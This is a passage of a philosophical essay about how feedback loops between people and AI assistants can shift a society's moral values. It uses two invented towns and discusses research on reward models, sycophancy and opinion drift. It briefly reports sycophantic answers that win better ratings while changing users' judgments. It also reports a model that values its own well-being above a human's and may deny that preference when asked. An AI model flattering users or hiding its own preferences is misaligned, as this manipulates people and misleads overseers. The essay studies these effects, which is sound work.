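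Weak AI influence can also move people's judgments a long way if nothing else constrains those judgments. In the first case of Tomašev and colleagues' model, where the user learns nothing from conditions, the point where user and assistant meet depends on the ratio of the rates at which they move toward each other, not on the size of those rates. If the user moves toward the assistant at a rate of only 0.01 per step and the assistant learns from the user at 0.1, they meet at about 0.09, close to where the user began. If the assistant also learns at 0.01, they meet halfway, but more slowly. So a small effect on people is harmless only if assistants adapt to people much faster than people adapt to assistants.

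### From people to AI

To train a model on preferences, a developer typically collects many comparisons in which someone has chosen the better of two answers. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

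In Alder, 52 in 100 early raters preferred the reassuring answer about visiting to the stern one, so the reassuring answer's score is higher by ln(52/48), or 0.08. In Birch, 48 in 100 preferred it, so its score is lower by the same amount.

The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *k* is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of a reassuring answer by *e*<sup>gap/*k*</sup>, where the gap is the difference in scores. Suppose both societies start with a model that reassures people half the time. With *k* = 0.1, Alder's new assistant reassures 69 per cent of the time and Birch's 31 per cent. With *k* = 0.02, they do so 98 and 2 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, and real scores depend on much else about an answer. But a slim majority among raters can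 become near unanimity in the model, depending on the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with whether people should reassure a grandmother.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* points out that training AI on people's ratings treats those ratings as if AI had not already influenced them. But a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* (2026), as summarized in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that flattering answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel, while making them trust and prefer the AI more. Because the answers that change people's judgment also earn better ratings, a developer who trains on those ratings will get more answers like them.

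Models also acquire preferences that nobody chose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a bell curve to each outcome, with a mean μ for how much the model values it and a variance σ² for how much its choices waver. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is

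Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of curves also predicts choices left out of the fitting, the preferences form a single ranking and are coherent in that sense. Larger models' choices fitted better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples went round in a circle, with the first outcome preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

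Some of these orderly rankings were appalling. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these trade-offs from curves fitted to many choices, and they note that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. A consistent ranking falls well short of BonJour's standard of coherence, but these preferences do fit together well, and hardly anyone would defend them.

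The larger models' rankings also resembled one another more closely. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text. If so, when a person checks one company's assistant against another's, agreement between the two is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

Later researchers have confirmed the order but questioned whether it amounts to a set of values. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven newer models predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) acknowledges that the original rankings held up under rewording and translation into seven languages, but argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which a developer deploys it. If so, Alder's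 companions and its assistants could express different values even if the same model ran both, and a single number for the AI's position would be too simple.

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that this training shapes Claude's endorsement of it, and so does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. It also wants to know where Claude disagrees. Giving disagreement more weight than endorsement seems right, since Claude would be disagreeing despite training that pushed it to agree. By the same reasoning, a user's agreement with Claude is weaker evidence if she formed her view by talking to Claude, though it should still count for more than Claude's own endorsement because she has other sources.

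### All the way round

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which a bias passed from people to an AI and then to new people. Fifty people saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. A new group then judged other sets and saw the network's answer to each one after giving their own. For comparison, Glickman and Sharot ran a second version of the experiment with people in place of the network.

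| Share of "more sad" answers | Network in the middle | People in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53% | 53% |
| Middle of the chain | 65% | 55% |
| New group, before exposure | 50% | 51% |
| New group, during exposure | 56% | 51% |

By the last block of trials, the new group in the first chain answered "more sad" 61 per cent of the time before seeing the network's answer for that set. People changed their answers in about 33 per cent of disagreements with the network but only 11 per cent of disagreements with a person. When Glickman and Sharot labelled human answers as an AI's, people changed their answers in 32 per cent of disagreements. Much of the AI's influence therefore came from its label.

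They traced the network's exaggeration to noise. When they trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it classified every picture as "more sad", because the pictures didn't help predict the labels and the best guess was always the majority label. Moral ratings are similarly noisy when raters disagree, so training an AI on them could also exaggerate the small gap between Alder's and Birch's raters.

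However, the face task has correct answers. Glickman and Sharot also did not retrain the network on the new group's judgments, so they completed the loop only once. In another task, with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate and a biased one made them more biased, to about the same degree, but people believed that the accurate one had influenced them more.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which also contains the theorem about double-counted evidence, repeats the circuit many times with simulated people. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 agents with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The same model played an authority that read all the agents' opinions and announced a combined view, which the agents used to revise their own. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations,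 the agents' opinions clustered near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

On one topic, the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people's average opinion rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds. It would have stayed near 0.5 if the authority had only averaged their opinions. Perhaps the rise came from the model's own leanings, or from a tendency to make opinions stronger when it summarises them. Because one small model played every part, the simulation can't show whether real people's opinions would shift in the same way.

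The same paper looks for traces of the loop in 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of broader and narrower clusters, and concentrated on the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if the smallest cluster containing each pair has 100 concepts, diversity is log 100 ÷ log 10,000, or 0.5. It would be 1 if the concepts had nothing in common and 0 if they were all the same.

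Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. More clearly, the trend in diversity bent downwards each of the three times the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the new version contributed to it. The researchers also ran six regressions that followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for each user's identity. All six pointed towards less diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

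A drop after an update might not involve the full loop. If the new version answers differently, people may write to it differently, whether or not it learned anything from earlier users. To isolate the effect of learning from users, a company could randomly give some users a model trained on recent ratings and others a model trained without them. It would have to measure opinions as well as concepts, because two people can argue opposite sides of a question in the same terms. The researchers suggest that AI companies are best placed to run randomised trials, though outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

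The experiments show that AI can change people's moral and political judgments, and the usage data suggest some narrowing, but none of this shows that a society and its AI have drifted together into an equilibrium. To show that, researchers would have to follow people and successive models until both stopped changing, and know how the people would have changed without AI. A control group can provide that comparison for a few weeks, but probably not for decades.

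## What it could mean for stable, shared values to be mistaken

Even a comparison that lasted for decades would not settle the argument between Alder and Birch. Suppose researchers showed that the values of Alder's people were now very different from what they would have been without AI. Birch's people would say this proves Alder wrong, while Alder's people would say it shows how much they had learned. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know what makes a value mistaken when everybody shares it, it fits with everything else they think, and nobody wants to change it. Philosophers have several answers, and some of them imply that Alder could not be wrong.

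### Moral facts

Moral realists think that moral judgments answer to facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, compares these facts to the fact that the Earth goes round the sun, which is true whatever anybody thinks or feels. Realists can easily explain how a whole society could be wrong. If relatives owe an old woman visits, Alder's people are wrong, however well their theory of dignity fits together. Otherwise Birch's people are wrong. So a realist can be fairly sure that one of the two societies is mistaken without knowing which.

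Finding out which is much harder. Sharon Street, an American philosopher, illustrates the difficulty with characters who are coherent but very strange. Her Caligula, a character borrowed from Allan Gibbard and named after the Roman emperor, values torturing people for fun. Others care above all about counting blades of grass or clasping their hands. None of them reasons badly or gets an ordinary fact wrong. Street argues that if moral truth is independent of what all these characters value, it is also independent of what we value, and we have no good reason to think we are the lucky ones who have found it. In a passage that *Moral lottery* (2011) quotes, she concludes that we are probably as "hopeless at recognizing it" as Caligula is.

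*Moral lottery* replies that Street treats moral truth like a lottery with one ticket for each possible set of values. People know that every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, but they know nothing like that about sets of values, so they need not give Caligula's the same chance of being right as their own. In Freivogel's simulations, for example, a typical topic had 22 stable results. If each were equally likely to be true, a person who reached one of them would have less than a 5 per cent chance of being right. But someone who is already confident that torture for fun is wrong can dismiss the results that permit it and divide her confidence among the rest.

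This seems a fair reply to Street, but it is open to everyone. Alder's people will say that no serious candidate for the moral truth would make an old woman depend on her family's goodwill. Birch's people will say that none would leave her to a machine. Both societies set the odds using values that the loop has shaped. They also know something about how they came to hold their views, and a story that starts with 52 raters in 100 instead of 48 does sound a little like a lottery. (An argument that attacks a belief by pointing to its causes is called a debunking argument.)

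Realism therefore leaves plenty of room for a jointly drifted equilibrium to be wrong, but doesn't help people recognise one.

### What follows from a person's own values

Street rejects realism. On her view, *Humean constructivism*, a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that they have this reason would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of all their other values, given the non-moral facts. People can still be wrong about their reasons, since thinking they have a reason isn't enough to give them one.

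Hopster uses the example of Laura to illustrate three ways a person can be mistaken by her own standards. Laura thinks that the bluefin tuna in a dish is a reason to order it. She may not know that bluefin tuna is an endangered species. She may know this, and believe that nobody should order endangered species, but fail to connect the two when the waiter comes. Or she may never have imagined that the tuna could be a reason against ordering the dish, because her parents always ordered it, although she wants to be the kind of person who considers such things.

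A constructivist could find similar mistakes in Alder. A grandson might stay at home because he thinks his grandmother is content. If she is lonely and he cares about that, he has a reason to visit her, whether or not he realises it. Everyone in Alder could make this mistake at once, particularly if they all rely on the companions to tell them how their grandmothers are. So constructivists can say that a shared and stable view is wrong.

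But once people have corrected all such mistakes, a constructivist must accept whatever differences are left. Suppose that Caligula knows every relevant fact, has a vivid imagination and is perfectly consistent, but still values torture. In her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", Street accepted that he would then be right that he has a reason to torture people. If Caligula and his victims can all be right by their own standards, Alder and Birch can be too. Realists think that at least one of two incompatible systems is false, while Street thinks there may be no further fact for either system to get wrong.

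Many people take the example of Caligula as proof that constructivism is false. *Objectivity and truth* (2010) summarises some of Street's answers. Real people hardly ever have the perfectly coherent beliefs and values that the example requires, and Caligula's values would probably seem less absurd if we could imagine him in full detail. Hopster adds that other people may have every reason to stop him, and that someone so bizarre might not count as a moral agent.

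These answers are less useful against Alder than against Caligula. A tired man who would rather not spend his Sunday in a care home is easy to imagine, and he is certainly a moral agent. Alder's people presumably still have some inconsistencies, but removing them might only produce a more consistent version of the same values. Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, hope to show that some moral judgments follow from every possible standpoint, including Caligula's. Even if they are right about torture, it would be surprising if merely having values committed everyone to the same view about visiting the old.

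Hopster's own proposal is that a moral judgment is more objective the more diverse the standpoints from which it follows. This fits how people talk about morality, since they treat some moral questions as more objective than others. Hopster reports that in a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues, people treated the question of whether abortion in the first three months is acceptable as objective in only 15 per cent of cases, compared with between 60 and 85 per cent for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. The judgment that somebody must keep an old woman fed and safe follows from both Alder's values and Birch's, so by Hopster's measure it is more objective than the judgment that her family must visit her.

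The loop could make judgments look more objective than they are. If everyone consults the same assistant, their standpoints become more alike, so more judgments will follow from all of them, even if nobody has learned anything. Hopster's measure can avoid this problem because it depends on how diverse the standpoints are, not on how many people hold them, so a million people with nearly the same outlook should count for little more than one. But applying the measure requires finding standpoints that the loop has not already made alike.

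A constructivist tests a judgment against the values a person has now, but Alder's values changed over thirty years. A woman who grew up before the companions arrived may think her granddaughter neglects her, while the granddaughter disagrees, and each may be right by her own standards. Constructivists can explain how either woman might misjudge what her values imply, but they can't easily say that replacing one set of values with the other was a mistake.

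### Values that survive improvement

Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes, such as approval or resolve, instead of describing moral facts. The philosopher Simon Blackburn calls his version *quasi-realism* because he tries to explain, using only attitudes, why people can speak of moral truth and error just as realists do. On his account, a man in Alder who says he might be wrong about visiting is worried that he would give up his view if he knew more, had more imagination or were less selfish, not that it fails to match a fact. Perhaps a week working in a care home would change his mind.

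This explains most of what people mean when they doubt their own values. But Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argued in 2007 that it breaks down for fundamental errors, which are errors that no improvement would remove. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. When a person worries that one of her own values is mistaken, she worries that some improvement would lead her to give it up.
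2. If the value is stable, no change that she would regard as an improvement would lead her to give it up.
3. So her stable values cannot be mistaken.
4. She can still think that other people's stable values are mistaken, because she judges those from her own point of view.

Each person would then be guaranteed to avoid a kind of error that everyone else might make, and could know this without checking anything, which is hard to believe about anyone. This would be particularly awkward in Alder, whose values are stable by definition. Someone in Birch could sensibly ask whether Alder's people had all gone wrong in a way that their own reflection would never correct, but nobody in Alder could sensibly ask this about themselves.

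In his 2009 reply, Blackburn denied that a quasi-realist must accept the third step, which assumes that a person's value must be right if nothing she could recognise as an improvement would dislodge it. Accepting this means taking a rather smug attitude towards one's own outlook, and Blackburn saw no reason to do so. People know of others whose outlooks are so limited that they would not recognise an improvement, and they can fear being like that themselves.

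Critics, including Sebastian Köhler, replied that Egan's problem returns. If the woman is not worried that her values would fail to survive a change she would recognise as an improvement, a quasi-realist still has to explain what state of mind her worry is, without appealing to independent moral facts. Expressivists still disagree about whether they can do this or should accept that nobody can coherently suspect their own values of fundamental error.

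Blackburn seems right that the fear makes sense, since people do have it. But that doesn't help them decide what to do next. The loop may have changed both what people in Alder value and what they count as an improvement. They may think that a calm talk with an assistant improves a person's judgment, and that a night beside a dying parent distorts it, because she will be frightened and upset. Rawls's filters would even support that view. People in Birch may think nobody understands the question until she has spent such a night. If each society uses its own standard of improvement, each will find that its values survive.

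### Progress without a destination

Philip Kitcher, another British philosopher, takes a pragmatist approach, which judges moral ideas by what they do for people. *The Ethical Project* (2011) describes ethics as a social technology. Early humans lived in small groups and often ignored one another's needs, and they invented rules to reduce the trouble this caused. People have been adjusting the rules ever since. Kitcher thinks moral progress consists in solving problems, not in getting closer to a truth that was there all along. Doctors can make progress against a disease without any idea of what perfect medicine would be like, and the abolition of slavery was progress in a similar way.

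Kitcher can therefore accept that there are rival systems. Two towns may build different bridges over the same river, and both bridges may be good. If Alder and Birch began with old people who had too little care and company, both may have made progress, and it doesn't matter that their theories of dignity contradict each other. He can also say that a stable, coherent system has failed if the problem it was supposed to solve remains.

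The loop may change what people count as a problem. Before the companions came to Alder, people thought an old woman had a problem if nobody visited her. Thirty years later, they think the problem is a visitor who comes out of guilt. Suppose 30 in 100 old people used to complain that nobody visited them, and only 3 in 100 do now. We can't tell from this drop whether the companions relieved their loneliness or the old people came to believe that wanting a visitor is selfish and stopped mentioning it.

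Kitcher discusses an older version of this difficulty in *Moral Progress* (2021). Many women once accepted that a profession was not for them, so they didn't complain about being kept out. Kitcher's remedy is a conversation among everyone affected, who have the best available information and try to find something they can all live with. That would help Alder if its people could have such a conversation. But they would get much of their information from assistants, and many old people would have discussed what to say with their companions beforehand.

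Some problems are harder to talk people out of than others. An assistant might persuade an old man that he doesn't need visitors, but probably not that his broken hip doesn't hurt. A pragmatist can use pain, hunger and fear to rule out some equilibria, including any in which people leave the old to starve and consider this dignified. This doesn't rule out Alder or Birch, since both feed their old people and treat their injuries. They disagree about a need that people can more easily learn to feel or to stop feeling.

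### Reflection without AI as a standard

If the loop can change what people count as a reason, an improvement or a problem, we might look for a standard that it has not influenced. The definition of a jointly drifted equilibrium suggests one, since it compares the shared values with the result of unassisted reflection. On this view, Alder's shared values are mistaken if its people would not have reached them on their own.

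*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for using hypothetical reflection as a standard. Yudkowsky intended it as a goal for a future superintelligent AI. In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so doing what he asked would not get him what he wanted. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

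The word "coherent" in the title means agreement between different people's extrapolated wishes, not the mutual support among beliefs that coherentists have in mind. Yudkowsky thought a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. He also thought the AI should need less agreement to keep humanity out of a particular future than to push humanity into one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, limits the AI to what most people would predictably want alike, which might include not being turned into paperclips. If people's extrapolated wishes about visiting the old conflicted, the AI would have no instruction to follow and should let people decide for themselves.

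Arbital's version differs somewhat from unassisted reflection, because its imagined people know everything the AI knows, while a society without AI would know much less. Without AI, Alder might have kept its belief in a duty to visit just because nobody had discovered how many old people dreaded the visits. A prediction of what people would have thought without AI is a claim about history, and it isn't obvious why they should defer to it. What they would think if they reflected under better conditions seems to matter more, but someone has to decide which conditions are better.

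Joe Carlsmith examined that decision in a 2021 essay, "On the limits of idealized values", which discusses the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an ideal version of her would value. In one example, a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her. Does her ideal self read it? She thinks of it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes.

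She might try to settle the matter by her present views about how to reflect, but these may conflict with one another or be mistaken. If she appeals instead to the views about reflection that she would have after reflecting, almost any procedure will pass, because people who have gone through a procedure tend to approve of it. Carlsmith points out that someone who can brainwash her into wanting only paperclips can probably also make her regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. So it counts for very little that Alder's people look back on the last thirty years with approval.

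Carlsmith thinks people can still imagine better versions of themselves, but he suggests treating these imagined selves as advisers instead of authorities. If they disagree, or if one of them wants something the person can't understand, she has to choose whom to trust, and he thinks no fact about her hypothetical selves can settle this choice.

### Four difficulties with the baseline

**People have never reflected without help.** They think with words they learned from their parents, arguments they met at school and examples from books, and courts and churches have shaped what they think about. Yudkowsky excluded the person someone would become by making her decisions "alone in a padded cell", since interaction with other people is part of how she would grow. But if teachers and libraries belong in the baseline, leaving out assistants needs some explanation. It is reasonable to worry that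 an assistant talks to millions of people at once and that companies train it on their approval, but the same worry would apply to a newspaper with those features, so it is not an objection to assistance itself.

It is also unclear which history without AI we should imagine, since there are many possible ones. Alder would still have been short of carers if nobody had invented the companions. It might have raised carers' pay, recruited carers from abroad or put more pressure on daughters, and after thirty years each of these policies would probably have led people to different views about visiting.

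**The reflection may have no single result.** The simulations of reflective equilibrium suggest this, and Carlsmith expects that even an ideally informed person might end up with different values if she had read the same books in a different order. Yudkowsky called this unpredictability *spread*. He also acknowledged that different reasonable ways of defining what people would want might lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own criterion. He was content with that as long as the result was a good place to live. But if reflection could lead people to many different sets of values, there is no single set from which to measure their distance. Alder's values might be far from one of these sets and close to another.

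**Reflection without AI may lead to worse values.** The duty to visit fell mostly on daughters, and without AI, Alder's people might have spent thirty years developing an elaborate justification for this. AI can also correct mistakes. In the experiment where a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, people who stayed closer to their unassisted views ended up with less accurate beliefs.

Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined showing America in 2000 to Americans from 1800. Many would have been horrified to learn that slavery had ended, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. The example shows people's first reactions, not what they would have concluded after two centuries of reflection. But it does show that differing from what its ancestors would have approved doesn't count against a society.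 Carlsmith mentions a friend who was distressed that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend would be free to reject such a self. If people are free to reject the results of ideal reflection, they are surely also free to reject the results of unassisted reflection.

**Once nearly everyone uses AI, nobody can observe how people would have reasoned without it.** A few people in Alder may refuse to use assistants, but they are unusual, and their neighbours, doctors and teachers do use them. Books from before the companions don't show what people would have gone on to think without them. A company could train a model only on those books and have it simulate thirty years of argument, but people would then be relying on an AI's guess about how they would have reasoned without AI, with nothing to check it against. Yudkowsky's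 proposal depends on predictions of this kind. He wanted a young AI to stop and call a programmer when the predictions became too uncertain, which would be sensible, but these predictions might reach that point quite early.

### Comparing ranges of results

The lack of a single result is the easiest of these difficulties to fix. Researchers could compare the range of results that people reach without AI with the range they reach with it, instead of asking how far a society is from the one result it would have reached without AI. AI might leave the range unchanged, narrow it, or move people outside it.

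The figures below are invented. They show the views that 100 similar towns might settle on without AI, and three ways the same towns might settle with it.

| View of visits by relatives | Without AI | With AI: range kept | With AI: range narrowed | With AI: moved outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strict duty | 40 | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| A duty unless a friend visits instead | 35 | 36 | 3 | 5 |
| Kind but optional | 25 | 26 | 95 | 15 |
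| A pastime like any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

If the range of views stays the same, AI has given people no new reason to doubt their values. They still have the old reason, which is that 100 towns reflecting by themselves reach three incompatible views.

If the range narrows, every town still holds a view that careful people could have reached without AI. But the chance that two towns picked at random agree has risen from about 34 to about 90 per cent, and this agreement is worth little if it comes from a quirk in the ratings that trained their assistants. It also leaves people without neighbours who have tried living by another view. But narrowing can be an improvement. Perhaps many towns without AI believed in a strict duty only because they wrongly thought that old people without visitors die within a year. If the assistants corrected this error, the range narrowed because people had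 a good reason to drop that view.

The case of towns that move outside the range is the hardest to judge. Eighty of them have adopted a view that none would have reached alone, and this might be a discovery or a delusion. Yudkowsky classified extrapolated wishes by *distance*. A person would readily agree with a short-distance wish once somebody explained it, a medium-distance wish would become obvious to her only after a long education, and a long-distance wish would remain incomprehensible. Researchers could apply this distinction by explaining the new view to people from towns without AI and seeing how they respond. If they accept it at once, they had probably just never thought of it. The explanation should not come from one of the assistants, since an assistant that had persuaded 80 towns might well persuade the rest, whatever the view's merits.

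A range has to include how often people reach each result. In Freivogel's small topics, every sentence belonged to some full equilibrium, so a range of everything that anybody could reach would exclude almost nothing. Suppose that one town in 100 would have come to see visits as a pastime without AI, and that 80 in 100 do so with it. The view is within the range either way, but people would want to know that AI has made it 80 times as common.

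Averages can also mislead. On the scale from 0 (a strict duty) to 1 (a pastime), half the towns without AI might settle at 0.1 and the other half at 0.9. Their average is 0.5, so a society that reached 0.5 with the help of AI would match the average even though no town without AI settled there.

One society would not be enough either. If Alder had settled on the view that visits are kind but optional, researchers could not tell from that result whether AI had left the range alone or narrowed it almost to that view. They would need many communities whose assistants did not all learn from the same people. If the whole world relies on a few assistants with much the same training, researchers may have only one result to look at.

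They would still have to estimate the column for towns without AI. A rough range is easier to estimate than exactly where those towns would end up, since researchers can study how groups without assistants reason over a few weeks and look at the variety of customs societies developed before AI.

Comparing ranges does not rule out the possibility that unassisted reflection ends somewhere worse, so the column for towns without AI is not a list of right answers. How much it matters that a society lies outside the range depends on whether AI more often takes people there by misleading them or by teaching them something. Suppose that 60 per cent of the societies whose values AI has made worse end up outside the range, compared with 30 per cent of other societies. If a society was equally likely to belong to either group, finding it outside the range makes it twice as likely to belong to the first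 group as to the second. If both figures were 60 per cent, the finding would make no difference. If the figures were reversed, it would be evidence that AI had not made the society's values worse.

Nobody knows the real figures, and people who disagree about visiting will probably also disagree about which societies got worse. So Alder's distance from the baseline is a reason to look more closely at what changed people's minds there, but it can't prove that Alder is mistaken. Its people may have learned something about their grandmothers, or they may only have heard slightly more often that they need not feel guilty.

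## Tests that look at the equilibrium itself

One way to test Alder's values is to examine them as they stand today. This can include how well they fit together, how many people accept them and what happens when something disturbs them, none of which requires a record of the last thirty years. A useful test would reject *drift*, where values moved only because people and AI kept adjusting to each other, and accept *progress*, where values moved because people learned something. Doing only one of these is easy, since a test could reject all drift by rejecting every change, or accept all progress by accepting every change.

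Suppose a test accepts 80 in 100 cases of progress and 40 in 100 cases of drift. Passing it doubles the odds that a society has made progress (80 ÷ 40), and failing it cuts them to a third (20 ÷ 60). A test that accepts 80 in 100 of both leaves the odds unchanged. Nobody knows the real rates, but people can often tell that a test would accept progress and drift at the same rate, and they can try it on changes they agree about. For example, a test that would have rejected the abolition of slavery is flawed.

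### Coherence, stability and approval

Alder's and Birch's theories do about equally well by BonJour's criteria for coherence, but Beisbart and Brun have stricter standards. Besides consistency and mutual support, they want a theory to have the virtues that scientists look for, such as accuracy, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and they want a moral theory to give definite answers that people can apply. These standards would rule out some systems, such as a theory of dignity too vague to settle whether to visit. They also give Alder and Birch more to disagree about. Alder's theory may be easier to apply, since people can usually tell whether an old woman depends on somebody's goodwill, while Birch's may cover more of what people value in each other's company. Which theory is better overall depends on how much each virtue counts.

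Strict standards can also leave more than one candidate. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, counted only full equilibria. In the simulations, people who started from different judgments still often reached different equilibria.

In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight imagines two packages of judgments, principles and background theories that contradict each other. Each is perfectly coherent, and nothing outside them favours either. After full consideration, a person accepts the first. Knight thinks this person should favour it, but only because it contains the judgments the person actually holds, since coherence cannot explain the choice. This seems right about one person reflecting alone. In Alder, however, the loop helped determine which judgments people hold, so using those judgments to choose between the packages lets the loop influence the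 choice.

A society might instead keep any change that makes its values more coherent. This rule would make both errors. It would often accept drift, because assistants are good at pointing out inconsistencies and suggesting principles that remove them. It could also reject progress, which may lower coherence for a time. When Alder's people first noticed that visiting fell mostly on daughters, they believed both that relatives owed visits and that the arrangement was unfair, and they had no theory that reconciled the two.

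Stability and general approval are worse tests, because every jointly drifted equilibrium has them by definition. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, a user who learns only from her assistant can settle with it anywhere on the visiting scale, and every such point passes both tests. But reforms usually begin with a minority whose views are still changing. A society that required stability and approval would therefore accept all settled drift and reject most progress at the start.

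David Copp, a philosopher who criticised reflective equilibrium in the 1980s, worried that people's considered judgments are an unstable standard for testing principles, because they can change when no relevant fact has changed. Knight replies that it is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing an argument or having a new experience, particularly when nobody's view of morality is beyond dispute. Copp had mentioned charisma and pressure to conform as possible causes of such changes, and Knight answers that a judgment is not genuinely reflective if it results from those. But to use this answer, people have to know what caused the judgment, and its stability may not show them, since a view absorbed from a charming assistant may be as stable as one reached by argument.

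### Closeness to earlier judgments

Comparing Alder's values with those its people held before the companions came would detect the change, because the values have moved from one end of the visiting scale towards the other. It would also flag any reform that moved values as far. Suppose a historian knows of ten cases of progress and ten of drift, with shifts of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 in each set. Three of each pass if the test allows shifts of up to 0.3, and seven of each if it allows up to 0.7. The test would be informative if drift usually went further than progress, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

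Philosophers have had much the same argument about reflective equilibrium itself. Critics such as Singer and Huemer complain that the method is too conservative, because it asks people to revise their judgments only enough to make them fit together. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved from narrow to wide reflective equilibrium partly to avoid this complaint.

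DePaul distinguishes two ways of using the method. In conservative reflection, a person changes her judgments only to remove conflicts among them, giving up those she was less committed to at the start. Once she has listed her initial judgments, DePaul says, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. In radical reflection, she may change any judgment whenever reflection leads her to, however sure of it she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whom Marx or Nietzsche converts to a new view of the world. DePaul objects that conservative reflection assumes people begin with as much of the moral truth as they will ever have, which is also a strong objection to judging Alder by its grandparents.

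Knight sides with DePaul and adds that people should seek out experiences that make up for biases in their upbringing. A white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, even if it contains no philosophical argument. By the same reasoning, someone in Alder should spend a week in a care home, and someone in Birch a week as the daughter whom everyone expects to visit. The advice is good, but it excludes corrupting experiences, and we cannot identify those by how far a person's judgments move, because a corrupting experience can move them as far as a corrective one.

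Catherine Elgin, an American philosopher, gives the strongest reason for keeping some tie to the starting point. She points out that a system may be coherent only because its holders have ignored whatever counted against it. She therefore thinks people should not give up the judgments they found credible at the start without a reason, though a good enough reason can overturn any of them. Beisbart and Brun require even less. They accept that there must be some limit, since otherwise a person could reach equilibrium by picking any theory and changing all her judgments to match. But they only forbid changing the subject, as when someone denies that promises have any force and so no longer has a theory of promises. This limit allows plenty of reform. It also allows Alder's system, because people there still have a theory of what the young owe the old.

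Baumberger and Brun describe equilibrium as a position that is stable between a conservative pull from a person's starting commitments and a progressive pull from her goals as an inquirer. How far she moves then depends on how strong each pull is. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested this with the computer model that Beisbart and colleagues built, running 11,250 setups under two sets of weights. Freivogel compared the results with two deliberately conservative procedures:

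- *Streamlining*: the person finds a smallest set of principles behind her initial commitments and then accepts exactly what follows from it.
- *Simplistic adaptation*: she keeps her initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random.

With one set of weights, the model did worse than streamlining on a measure of distance and worse than simplistic adaptation at removing inconsistencies. With the other set, it did better on both, and its theories were simpler than those streamlining produced. Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative if people give a lot of weight to having a systematic theory that fits their commitments.

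This is a fair answer to the critics, who said that the method could not take people far from their prejudices. But the sentences in the model have no content, so a large revision counts as a success whatever the person ends up believing. The weights that lead her to give up a prejudice could also lead her to give up a good judgment that doesn't fit a tidy system.

### Input from outside the loop

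BonJour wanted a coherent system to keep taking in observations, which people form involuntarily and which may contradict what they already believe. A moral counterpart would also have to be involuntary, have some initial credibility, and not be a product of the loop. Spontaneous moral reactions are an obvious candidate. For example, a man walks into a care home, sees an old woman alone with her companion, and is appalled without having reasoned his way to that reaction.

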